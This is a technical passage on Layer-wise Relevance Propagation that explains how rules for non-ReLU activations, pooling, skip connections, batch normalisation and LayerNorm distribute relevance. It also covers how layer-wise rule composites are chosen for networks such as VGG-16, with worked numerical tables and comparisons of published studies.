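Negative activations also cause problems in the linear layers before and after the activation function. The layer after a GELU or SiLU can receive negative inputs, and the plain γ-rule fails on these, as the previous section showed. In the layer before, the γ- and z⁺-rules assume that a neuron with relevance has a positive sum, so that its positive contributions produced its output. ReLU guarantees this, but a GELU or SiLU neuron can have relevance despite a negative sum.

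Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start from a z⁺-rule that drops negative inputs as well as negative weights. To handle the negative inputs that GELU produces, they replace it with a rule that selects connections by the sign of the product x_i w_ij, as Julia-XAI's z⁺-rule does. Neither of their rules depends on the sign of the neuron's sum.

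Suppose a GELU neuron has inputs (0.2, 0.2, −0.1) and weights (1, −1, 1). Its contributions are 0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, which sum to −0.1, so its output is about −0.05. Suppose also that the next layer gives this output a negative weight, so that it supports the explained class and the neuron has one unit of relevance.

| Rule | To x₁ | To x₂ | To x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | −3.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
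| Plain γ-rule, γ = 2 | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| Positive products only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | −1.14 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| Generalised γ-rule, γ = 2 | −0.29 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Inputs x₂ and x₃ brought the sum below zero, so they should have positive relevance, and x₁ should have negative relevance. LRP-0 gets these signs right. The plain γ-rule enlarges the messages at γ = 0.25, although it is meant to shrink them, and reverses all three signs at γ = 2. Keeping only positive products assigns all the relevance to x₁, the only input that counteracted the neuron's negative output.

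The generalised γ-rule from the previous section keeps all three signs right. Its formula is

R_i = (z_ij + γ z_ij^s) / (Σ_i z_ij + γ Σ_i z_ij^s) · R_j

where z_ij^s is the positive part of z_ij if z_j is positive and the negative part if z_j is negative. The denominator is z_j plus further terms of the same sign, so it can't cancel. As γ grows, the rule approaches a sign-aware z⁺-rule, which would give x₂ two thirds of the relevance here and x₃ one third.

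*Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) extends the γ-rule in this way to explain a network with leaky ReLUs. It sets γ to 0.25 in layers 1–17 and to zero in layers 18–35, on the grounds that the first layers especially need the added robustness. With ordinary ReLUs, the formula reduces to the plain γ-rule. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* states it for any activation function with ρ(0) = 0, which includes GELU and SiLU but not the sigmoid. *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* applies the generalised rule to a network that predicts patient survival.

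*HiLRP* sets γ = 0.25 in all linear layers and gives the plain formula rather than the sign-aware one, although many of these layers receive negative inputs. It argues that relevance is conserved for every value of γ, so γ affects visual quality and the balance of signs but not validity. However, the plain γ-rule conserves relevance in both rows of the table, including the row where every sign is reversed, so conservation is a weak justification for using the plain formula.

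### Average and max pooling

Pooling shrinks an image representation by replacing each small window of values with a single number. Average pooling takes the mean, so it is a linear layer in which all N weights are 1/N. The redistribution formula therefore gives input i the share x_i / Σ x_k. Although the weights are equal, larger activations receive larger shares because they contribute more to the mean. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives the same shares by deep Taylor decomposition with the origin as reference point. Each input's relevance is then its activation times a constant, as the derivation requires.

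Max pooling outputs only the largest value in the window. Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to that input, a rule called winner-take-all. *What is relevant in a text document?* compares this rule to training, where the gradient also passes only through the largest input. Zennit therefore leaves the gradient of max pooling unchanged. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that Montavon and colleagues instead recommended dividing relevance in proportion to the activations.

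A third option between these two is the "max-take-most" rule, which *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) obtains by expanding a soft version of the maximum. For the usual soft maximum, (1/β) log Σ exp(βx_i), input i gets the share exp(βx_i) / Σ exp(βx_k) of the relevance. This β is unrelated to the one in the αβ-rule. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) describes it as the "stiffness" of the redistribution. A large β approaches winner-take-all, and a small one spreads the relevance almost evenly.

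The table divides 4 units of relevance in a window with the values 4, 3.9, 1 and 0.

| Rule | To 4 | To 3.9 | To 1 | To 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-take-most, β = 10 | 2.92 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Max-take-most, β = 1 | 2.03 | 1.83 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| In proportion to activations | 1.80 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

Winner-take-all matches max-pooling exactly, since small changes to the other three inputs don't affect the output. However, if the second value rises from 3.9 to 4.1, all the relevance moves to another position even though the output hardly changes. Across a whole image, this makes the heatmap sparse and grainy. Proportional division shifts relevance gradually, which is why *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* credits it with ensuring continuity.

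Proportional division has a drawback too, because it gives 0.45 units of relevance to the input with value 1, which would affect the output only if both larger inputs were removed. The share given to the 3.9 is easier to justify, because that input would almost fully replace the 4 if the 4 were removed. Max-take-most with a moderate β gives relevance to the largest input and the close runner-up, and almost none to the rest. It also works with negative activations, for which proportional shares can have the wrong sign or a denominator of zero.

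There is little direct evidence on how the heatmaps differ. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) found that proportional redistribution through max pooling gave smoother maps than sending everything to the most active unit. But it tested RectGrad, a gradient-based method whose maps are also rough because it cuts off values below a threshold. Smoother maps are also not necessarily more accurate.

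### Division at an addition

A skip connection carries a block's input past the block's layers and adds it to their output. ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers, consist mostly of such blocks, and Transformers use skip connections as well. If the skip connection supplies s and the block's layers supply m, the output is y = s + m. This is a linear layer with two weights of 1, so the redistribution formula divides the relevance in proportion to the summands:

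R_s = (s / y) · R, R_m = (m / y) · R

LRP then propagates each share back through its own branch. In ResNets, the relevance at the block's input is the sum of the relevance from both branches (*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, 2024).

Whether software needs an explicit rule for these additions depends on whether it sends gradients or relevance backward. The gradient of a sum passes unchanged to both summands, s and m. An implementation based on Gradient×Input multiplies this gradient by s and m, which gives the proportional shares automatically. *HiLRP* therefore needs no rule for additions. Zennit sends relevance backward, and copying it to both branches would double the total. ResNet-50 has 16 such additions, so the total could grow by a factor of 2¹⁶ = 65,536. To prevent this, Zennit can replace each skip connection with an explicit sum module and assign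 it a rule that divides by the output.

### When the branches nearly cancel

Suppose the skip connection supplies 5 and the block supplies −4.9, so the output is 0.1. The table shows how output relevances of 0.1 and 1 are split between the two, with the skip connection's share first.

| Division | Relevance 0.1 | Relevance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 and −4.9 | 50 and −49 |
| Proportional, ε = 0.1 | 2.5 and −2.45 | 25 and −24.5 |
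| By absolute values | 0.051 and 0.049 | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| Equal | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Proportional division multiplies both summands by the same factor, R/y, where R is the incoming relevance and y is the sum. Suppose the summands are 5 and −4.9, so y is 0.1. If R is also 0.1, the factor is 1 and the shares equal the summands. Each share is about 50 times larger in magnitude than R, but each summand is also about 50 times larger than y. If R is 1, the factor is 10 and the shares are 50 and −49. These shares can be correct, for example if the next layer multiplies y by 10, because the branches then contribute 50 and −49 to its output. But the factor can also be large because a rule applied nearer the output ignored the activations, as the flat rule does. In that case, the shares overstate both branches' contributions.

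Chefer and colleagues illustrate the instability with the summands e^a and 1 − e^a, which add up to 1. With one unit of relevance and a = 10, the shares are about 22,026 and −22,025. The factor R/y is 1 here, so the large shares come entirely from the large summands. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two branches afterwards.

Large shares of opposite sign may not cancel again closer to the input. The skip connection passes its 5 units to a single position, while the block's convolutions spread the −4.9 units over neighbouring positions and channels. The heatmap can then show strong positive and negative relevance around a neuron that hardly affected the output.

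A stabiliser reduces this only if ε is comparable in size to the output. Setting ε = 0.1 halves both shares and absorbs half of the relevance. Julia-XAI's default of 0.000001 changes almost nothing here. An ε of 1 would shrink the shares in the second column to 4.5 and −4.5 but absorb 91% of the relevance.

### Alternatives to proportional division

Splitting relevance in proportion to absolute values avoids large shares without absorbing any of it. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared this split with an equal one on a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They also tested whether skip connections that copy their input unchanged should get any relevance. Their perturbation test score is the area under the curve when pixels are added in order of relevance minus the area when they are removed, so higher is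 better.

| Division at the addition | Unchanged skips get no relevance | Unchanged skips get relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| By absolute values | 0.510 | 0.545 |

Absolute values did best, but only when every skip connection received relevance. The comparison left out the standard rule, signed proportional division, so it doesn't show whether absolute values are better. Absolute values also suit this set-up because Otsuki and colleagues used the z⁺-rule in the linear layers and explained a probability, so negative relevance never appeared. In the example above, absolute values give the block a positive share even though it cancelled almost everything the skip connection supplied.

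The differences in the table are also small compared with the effect of rounding, a step unrelated to skip connections. Otsuki and colleagues round the final relevances to a few levels, which alone raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510 in one configuration. Without rounding, that configuration scored barely higher than Grad-CAM, an older heatmap method (0.371).

An even simpler rule divides relevance equally among the inputs of an addition. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) uses this rule and calls it LRP-0, although LRP-0 would divide relevance in proportion to the inputs. Equal division gives a block half the relevance even when the block outputs zero.

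*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) calculates relative contributions separately for each branch at a skip connection. The two sets of values therefore have no common scale, and adding them directly produces visible artefacts when their magnitudes differ, so the paper normalises both before summing. Standard LRP does not need this step because it divides one amount of relevance between the branches at the addition, which leaves both shares in the same unit.

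## Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers rescale activations to a similar range, which makes deep networks easier to train. How LRP should treat them depends on where the scale comes from. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, uses fixed values after training, so it is a linear layer with a bias. LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the usual choices in Transformers, compute their scale from the current input, which makes them nonlinear.

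### Merging batch normalisation into a linear layer

During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of each channel over a batch of examples. At test time it uses running averages μ and σ² instead:

BN(x) = a (x − μ) + b_BN, with a = w_BN / √(σ² + ε)

The network learns w_BN and b_BN. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the ε-rule.

Two affine maps in a row make one affine map, so a neighbouring linear layer can take over the normalisation. This is an example of canonisation, which means rewriting a network into an equivalent form before applying propagation rules. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the merged parameters for both orders:

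| Order | Merged weight | Merged bias |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, then BN | a_j w_ij | a_j (b_j − μ_j) + b_BN,j |
| BN, then linear | a_i w_ij | b_j + Σ_i w_ij (b_BN,i − a_i μ_i) |

VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet place normalisation after the convolution. When normalisation comes first, merging the two layers is a problem if the convolution pads its input with zeros. The padding is added after normalisation, so outputs at the border lack some terms of the bias sum, and the merged bias varies with position. A standard convolutional layer can't represent this, because it has only one bias per channel.

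DenseNets are harder still. Their blocks apply batch normalisation, then a ReLU, then a convolution, and each block's output feeds many later blocks, so there is no single earlier layer to merge with. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalisation and the ReLU. Let z = μ − b_BN / a be the input at which the normalisation outputs zero. Then

ReLU(BN(x)) = BN(max(x, z)) if a > 0

ReLU(BN(x)) = BN(min(x, z)) if a < 0

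and the normalisation now sits directly before the convolution. (For negative w_BN, their printed formula has the condition x < −z, but the identity requires x < z.)

As a side effect of the swap, a neuron that the ReLU would have set to zero now outputs z. The merged bias cancels its contribution in the forward pass, but LRP-0 still assigns a share of the relevance to that contribution, and the identity rule would pass it further down. An inactive neuron can therefore receive relevance in the rewritten network that it would not receive in the original.

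### Why merging changes the relevance

The example neuron has inputs (2, 1, 1) and weights (1, 1, −2), so its sum is 1. If a batch normalisation with b_BN = 0 follows it, the output is 1 both with a = 2 and μ = 0.5 and with a = −1 and μ = 2. After merging, the contributions are 4, 2 and −4 with a bias of −1 in the first case, and −2, −1 and 2 with a bias of 2 in the second.

The table shows one unit of relevance divided among the three inputs. "Separate" means applying the rule first to the normalisation, treated as a linear layer with one input, and then to the neuron. "Bypassed" means using the identity rule for the normalisation. The z⁺-rule here includes positive biases in its denominator.

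| Treatment | Rule | a = 2, μ = 0.5 | a = −1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | LRP-0 | 4, 2, −4 | −2, −1, 2 |
| Separate | LRP-0 | 4, 2, −4 | −2, −1, 2 |
| Bypassed | LRP-0 | 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, −2 |
| Merged | z⁺ | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Separate | z⁺ | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bypassed | z⁺ | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

Merging changes the result under the z⁺-rule but not under LRP-0, where the factor z_j cancels across the two successive divisions. With the negative scale, raising x₃ raises the output, and the merged layer gives x₃ a positive weight. When the layers are kept separate, the normalisation has a single contribution of −1 and a bias of 2, so under the z⁺-rule the bias absorbs all the relevance before any reaches the inputs. Bypassing the normalisation is worse, since it gives all the relevance to x₁ and x₂, which both lower the output.

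When a normalisation layer follows a linear layer, merging the two multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same scale. If the scale is positive, it cancels in the z⁺-rule, so merging can change the z⁺ explanation only through the bias. When the normalisation comes first, each input has its own scale, so merging also changes the proportions in which relevance is distributed among the inputs.

Merging therefore makes the relevance scores independent of whether the normalisation was stored as a separate layer, which removes one violation of implementation invariance. Others remain, such as the flat rule's sensitivity to connections with zero weight.

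### Experiments with merged networks

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared merging with bypassing, using the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers and the z^B-rule for the pixels. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the heatmaps hardly differed, apart from slightly less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. On a network with seven convolutional layers and 93.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, merging increased the contrast between object and background, most visibly where the background was uneven or close to the object in colour.

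The conference version by Guillemot and colleagues adds results for a pretrained VGG-16 (26.63% top-1 error on ImageNet) and again reports more accurate heatmaps. In that network the normalisation is between the convolution and the ReLU, so any improvement must come from the biases and channels with a negative scale.

All these comparisons were made by eye. Guillemot and colleagues expected a good heatmap to mark the object's contours and leave the background white. This criterion tests whether the heatmap matches a person's expectations rather than whether it matches what the network does. They acknowledge that a quantitative measure would be more reliable.

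Merging did not help the fully connected digit networks. A network without batch normalisation reached 97.81% accuracy and gave usable heatmaps. Two networks with batch normalisation reached 97.42% and 98.31%, but their heatmaps were unusable whether the normalisation was merged or bypassed. In the examples described, relevance covered the whole centre of the image. Guillemot and colleagues suspect that the dataset is partly responsible, because its digits are always in the same place, and they advise caution when combining batch normalisation with fully connected layers.

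The alternative to merging is a propagation rule designed for batch normalisation. Guillemot and colleagues mention one earlier study that tested several such rules on MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet and proposed a new one intended to work across architectures.

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of canonisation more broadly. They tested VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with up to 640 images each. They repeated the tests on Pascal VOC because ImageNet objects tend to be centred, which favours any method that just marks the centre. They also tested a Relation Network, which answers questions about synthetic scenes. Its last batch normalisation layer feeds a layer that also receives the encoded question, so they had to merge the normalisation only with the weights that act on the image.

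Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness, robustness to small input changes, localisation, conciseness and whether the explanation changes with the class. Canonisation generally helped for every architecture, but how much depended on the measure. These results are stronger evidence than heatmaps judged by eye, though Pahde and colleagues also note that some of the measures conflict with each other.

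### Local renormalisation

Merging requires a fixed scale. Local renormalisation, which some older image classifiers use, has no fixed scale because it divides each activation by a term that grows with the activity of its neighbours:

y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

Here b and c are positive constants, and the sum includes x_k itself. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, derived a rule for it from a Taylor expansion. They compare the actual input with one in which only neuron k is active. Expanding around that second point would give the neighbours no relevance, because there the derivative of y_k with respect to each neighbour is zero. So they take the gradient at the actual input instead:

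y_k ≈ x_k / (1 + b x_k²)^c − 2bc Σ_{j≠k} x_k x_j² / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

The first term sets neuron k's share of the relevance and the others set its neighbours' shares, rescaled so that the shares sum to one. For b = c = 1 and two neurons with activation 1, the terms are 0.5 and −0.22. For every unit of relevance, neuron k gets 1.8 units and its neighbour gets −0.8, which is negative because the neighbour suppressed neuron k.

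The baseline treats the scale as constant, so it passes all the relevance to x_k. Binder and colleagues compared it with the Taylor rule in a perturbation test that replaces pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant. The table gives the change in the area under the score curve when the Taylor rule replaces the constant scale, measured on 5,000 images per dataset. A smaller area is better, so negative values favour the Taylor rule.

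| Rule in the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| ε = 0.01 | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| ε = 100 | 8.47 | 5.34 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.29 | −0.39 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.98 | −1.06 |

The Taylor rule helped a lot with ε = 1 and ε = 0.01, which were also the best settings overall. It made almost no difference with the αβ-rule, and it made the results worse with ε = 100. On CIFAR-10 it gave small gains with both rules tested, lowering the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with ε = 0.01 and from 56.13 to 53.82 with α = 2 and β = 1. Whether the neighbours should get relevance seems to depend on the rules in the surrounding layers. Binder and colleagues suggest that a large ε smooths out small contributions anyway.

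### The relevance collapse in LayerNorm

A Transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by a vector of N numbers, its features. LayerNorm centres and rescales this vector:

y_i = (x_i − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε)

RMSNorm leaves out the centring and divides by the root mean square, √((1/N) Σ x_k² + ε). Both layers then multiply each feature by a learned weight, and LayerNorm also adds a learned bias. Like batch normalisation, this last step is affine and can be merged into a following linear layer, but the division can't.

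Each token has its own mean and variance, computed over its N features. Ali and colleagues describe N as the number of tokens in the sequence, which can mislead, but their derivation is correct if N is the number of features.

Under Gradient×Input, an output y_j conserves relevance if Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i = y_j. The left side is the rate at which y_j changes when all inputs grow by the same factor t, evaluated at t = 1. Scaling the vector by t multiplies the centred value x̃_j = x_j − E[x] by t and the variance by t², so

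y_j(t) = t x̃_j / √(t² Var[x] + ε)

Differentiating at t = 1 gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i = x̃_j / √(Var[x] + ε) − x̃_j Var[x] / (Var[x] + ε)^(3/2) = y_j (1 − Var[x] / (Var[x] + ε))

The factor in parentheses is the same for every output, so it applies to the total:

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (Var[x] + ε)) Σ_j R(y_j)

With Var[x] = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about one millionth of the relevance remains. (Achtibat and colleagues describe the loss as 99%, but the formula gives 99.9999%.) The relevance is lost because LayerNorm is designed to remove the overall size of the vector. Doubling all the features leaves the output almost unchanged, and the near-zero total from Gradient×Input correctly reflects this.

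Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse. The individual relevances can be large, as long as they cancel. The problem also appears in whole networks. For a Transformer that classifies digits, Ali and colleagues plotted the inputs' summed relevance under Gradient×Input against the output score and found the two almost anticorrelated.

### Holding the scale constant

Ali and colleagues' repair is to treat α = 1 / √(Var[x] + ε) as a constant during the backward pass. LayerNorm then becomes the linear map αCx, where C = I − (1/N)·11ᵀ is the centring matrix, which subtracts the mean from each feature. Applying LRP-0 to this map gives the LN-rule:

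R(x_i) = Σ_j [x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_k x_k (δ_kj − 1/N)] R(y_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The constant α cancels. The denominator is just the centred value x̃_j, and the fractions for each j sum to one, so the rule conserves relevance. In software, the programmer only has to detach the square root from the gradient computation, as with the fraction g(z)/z for GELU and SiLU. In Ali and colleagues' perturbation tests, this change helped more than their separate repair for attention.

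The table compares the two methods for a token with four features when the explained score is y₁. Both inputs have centred values (1, 1, −1, −1), so y₁ is 1 in each case if ε is negligible.

| Input | Method | To x₁ | To x₂ | To x₃ | To x₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Gradient×Input | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | LN-rule | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
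| (11, 11, 9, 9) | Gradient×Input | 5.5 | −5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (11, 11, 9, 9) | LN-rule | 8.25 | −2.75 | −2.25 | −2.25 | 1 |

The LN-rule restores the total relevance in both cases. But if 10 is added to every feature, the rule turns one unit of relevance into 8.25 and −7.25, even though LayerNorm removes the shift. This is the cancellation problem of LRP-0, and the centring step causes it. RMSNorm has no centring step, so holding its scale constant gives the identity rule, under which x₁ would receive exactly the relevance of y₁.

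### A derivation from reference point zero

Achtibat and colleagues treat the centring as a linear layer too, with the ε-rule, and use the identity rule for the division. In effect this is the same repair, but they derive it from deep Taylor decomposition instead of presenting it as a practical fix. Write the division as f_j(x) = x_j / g(x), where g is the square root and the features have mean zero. Its derivatives are

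∂f_j/∂x_i = δ_ij / g(x) − x_j (∂g/∂x_i) / g(x)²

At the reference point x̃ = 0 the second term vanishes because x_j is zero. Each output then depends only on its own input, with slope 1/g(0) = 1/√ε. (The paper prints 1/ε, but its own definition of g gives the square root.) Expanding around this point yields

f_i(x) = x_i / √ε + b̃_i

where b̃_i collects the approximation error. Since output i has only one input, Achtibat and colleagues either drop b̃_i or assign it to that input. Both choices give R(x_i) = R(y_i).

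The expansion is very inaccurate, but its slope does not affect the result. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope is 1,000. A feature with value 1 in a vector with variance 1 has an output of about 1, so the linear term is 1,000 and the error term is −999. Any other expansion in which each output depends only on its own input would also give the identity rule.

The rule depends on the reference point. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an earlier LRP variant for translation models expanded LayerNorm around the actual input and spread the error term equally over all the features. That also conserves relevance, but it can give relevance to a feature whose value is zero, and the ε-rule in the layer below then divides by a value close to zero. The identity rule avoids this instability, which is a better argument for it than its derivation. A zero feature stays zero after the normalisation layer's division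 and normally receives no relevance from above.

### What a constant scale ignores

Holding the scale constant assumes that the features do not affect it. Suppose RMSNorm receives the features x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 7. Their root mean square is 5, so the outputs are y₁ = 0.2 and y₂ = 1.4. Suppose also that y₁ is the score being explained. If x₂ were 0, y₁ would be 1.41, so x₂ reduces y₁ to about a seventh of that value.

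| Method | To x₁ | To x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.196 | −0.196 | 0 |
| Constant scale | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expansion as in Binder et al. | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.2 | −1.21 | −1.01 |

If the normalisation scale is treated as constant, x₂ gets no relevance for shrinking the other feature. Gradient×Input reflects the suppression, but its scores sum to zero. The expansion that Binder and colleagues used for local renormalisation conserves relevance and gives x₂'s relevance the correct sign, but its linear approximation greatly underestimates the effect.

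This case is extreme for two reasons. First, when a vector has thousands of features of similar size, each has little influence on the norm, so treating the scale as constant introduces little error for any single feature. The error is larger when a few large features dominate the norm. Second, LayerNorm and RMSNorm work within one token, so the error first affects only how relevance is divided among that token's features. It can still reach other tokens, because some of those features may come from the token's own skip connection and others from attention to the rest of the sentence.

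The existing comparisons don't show clearly how much this matters in practice. Ali and colleagues compared the constant scale with plain Gradient×Input, which suffers from the collapse. Achtibat and colleagues cite their own experiments as evidence that the simplification is faithful, but both LRP variants they compared use it. Neither group tested a rule that conserves relevance and also gives features a share for changing the norm. The closest evidence is Binder and colleagues' result for local renormalisation, where such a rule did clearly better when combined with an ε-rule with a small ε. Achtibat and colleagues also use that kind of ε-rule in the linear layers of language models.

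## Assigning rules across a whole convolutional network

A composite assigns one propagation rule to each layer or layer type of a network. The first applications of LRP instead used a single rule from the output to the pixels. This is simpler, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) still describes α = 1, β = 0 in every hidden layer as an alternative default for images, with the advantage of having no free parameter. But a rule that works well in one part of an image classifier can work badly in another, so many practitioners now combine several rules.

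### Why one rule everywhere works poorly

Kohlbrenner and colleagues gave VGG-16 a photograph of a dog and a cat and explained its scores for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat". When they used a single rule in all layers, the two heatmaps marked much the same areas. LRP-0 also produced very noisy heatmaps, while the αβ-rule produced clean ones.

The αβ-rule's problem starts near the output. LRP uses the explained class only once in the backward pass, when it sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to f(x). Below that neuron, the fractions depend on weights and activations but not on the class. Any difference between the dog and cat explanations must therefore arise near the output and persist through the lower layers.

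Suppose three neurons below the output respond to fur, cat ears and a dog's snout, with activations 4, 1 and 1. The "cat" output has weights 1, 2 and −2, and the "dog" output has weights 1, −2 and 2, so both scores are 4. The table shows how one unit of relevance is divided.

| Rule | Explained class | Fur | Cat ears | Dog snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Cat | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| LRP-0 | Dog | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
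| z⁺ | Cat | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| z⁺ | Dog | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

Under LRP-0, the relevance of the cat ears differs by one unit between the two classes. Under the z⁺-rule, it differs by only a third of a unit, and the fur, which does not help tell the animals apart, dominates both explanations.

Further down the network, LRP-0's gradient noise is the bigger problem. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, so using a different rule in the convolutional layers avoids LRP-0 in most of the layers where its noise would build up.

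### The usual composite

The standard composite changes the rule on the way through the network. From input to output, it looks like this:

| Part of the network | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | z^B or flat | Pixels have a bounded range, and zero does not mean that a pixel is absent |
| Other convolutions | γ, z⁺ or αβ | Inputs from ReLUs are non-negative, and favouring positive contributions reduces gradient noise |
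| Fully connected layers | ε or LRP-0 | Output scores can be negative, and signed relevance keeps the classes apart |

Rules can be assigned across a network in many ways. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the αβ-rule with α = 1 or α = 2 as the common choice for convolutions. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues decrease γ exponentially from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers, so the rule changes gradually instead of at one boundary.

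The flat rule can also cover more than the first layer. Because it spreads relevance evenly over each filter's patch, every additional flat layer makes the heatmap coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tried it in the first three convolutional layers and in all of them. Using it in all of them reduced the heatmap to a rough map of the object's location. Coarser heatmaps can be easier to read, or easier to compare across networks of different depths, but they lose whatever the lower layers could reveal about edges and textures.

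### Three recipes for VGG-16

Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), which he updated in 2019 to accompany an overview of LRP, explains VGG-16's "castle" score for a photograph of a castle. Zennit provides ready-made assignments of rules to layers, called composites, including EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonGammaBox. The table shows how the tutorial and these two composites assign rules to VGG-16's layers.

| Layers of VGG-16 | Montavon | EpsilonPlusFlat | EpsilonGammaBox |
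|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | z^B | Flat | z^B |
| Convolutions 2–7 | γ = 0.25 | z⁺ | γ = 0.25 |
| Convolutions 8–13 | ε-rule, large ε | z⁺ | γ = 0.25 |
| Three fully connected layers | LRP-0 | ε-rule | ε-rule |
| ReLUs | Identity | Identity | Identity |
| Max pooling | As average pooling | Winner-take-all | Winner-take-all |

Montavon's backward pass starts with the castle score of 11.03 and sets the relevance of the other 999 outputs to zero. In convolutions 8–13, ε is a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's sums, so it scales with each layer and mainly reduces the relevance passed back through neurons that are barely active.

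For the first layer, the z^B-rule requires the lowest and highest possible pixel values. VGG-16 receives standardised pixels, so Montavon applies the same preprocessing to black and white. For the red channel, the resulting bounds are about −2.12 and 2.25. He then adds up the relevance of the three colour channels at each pixel.

The resulting heatmap marks the castle's outline as evidence for "castle" and gives negative relevance to a traffic sign and a roof on the left. This is plausible because "street sign" and "thatched roof" were also among the ten highest-scoring classes. However, this is a single image judged by eye. The tutorial uses it to teach the implementation and does not compare the settings with others.

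Zennit's presets assign rules by layer type, whereas Montavon's recipe also depends on depth. On VGG-16, the two give fairly similar results in the top layers, because the ε of 10⁻⁶ in Zennit's sample code makes the ε-rule nearly the same as LRP-0. They differ most in convolutions 8–13, where Zennit's EpsilonPlusFlat preset discards all negative contributions and Montavon's recipe keeps them.

The mix of rules that a layer-type preset produces also depends on the architecture. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, so EpsilonPlusFlat applies the z⁺-rule almost everywhere. The network also needs canonisation before the rules are applied, because it has skip connections and batch normalisation.

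### How well composites locate objects

Until 2019 the evidence for composites was mostly visual. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested them with the same bounding-box measure as the single rules, in a plain version μ and a version μ_w that corrects for the box's size:

μ = R_in / R_tot

μ_w = μ · S_tot / S_in

Here R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are their areas. If a box covers 20% of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and μ_w is 3. The weighting raises the score more for smaller objects.

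One network was a CaffeNet with a mean average precision of 72.12 on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, which gave about 15,000 pairs of an image and a class present in it. The other was a VGG-16 with 90.1% top-5 accuracy, tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A masking test checked that the bounding box is the right place to look by covering either the object or everything else with the dataset's mean pixel values. Covering the object lowered the class score more sharply in both networks, especially for small objects. The networks may still use some context, but they rely mainly on the objects.

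Every composite in the table uses LRP-0 or a small ε in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutions.

| Rules | CaffeNet, μ_w | CaffeNet, μ | VGG-16, μ_w | VGG-16, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.48 | 0.504 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat first layer | 2.60 | 0.535 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
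| α = 2 in all layers | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| α = 1 in all layers | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| Same relevance everywhere | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

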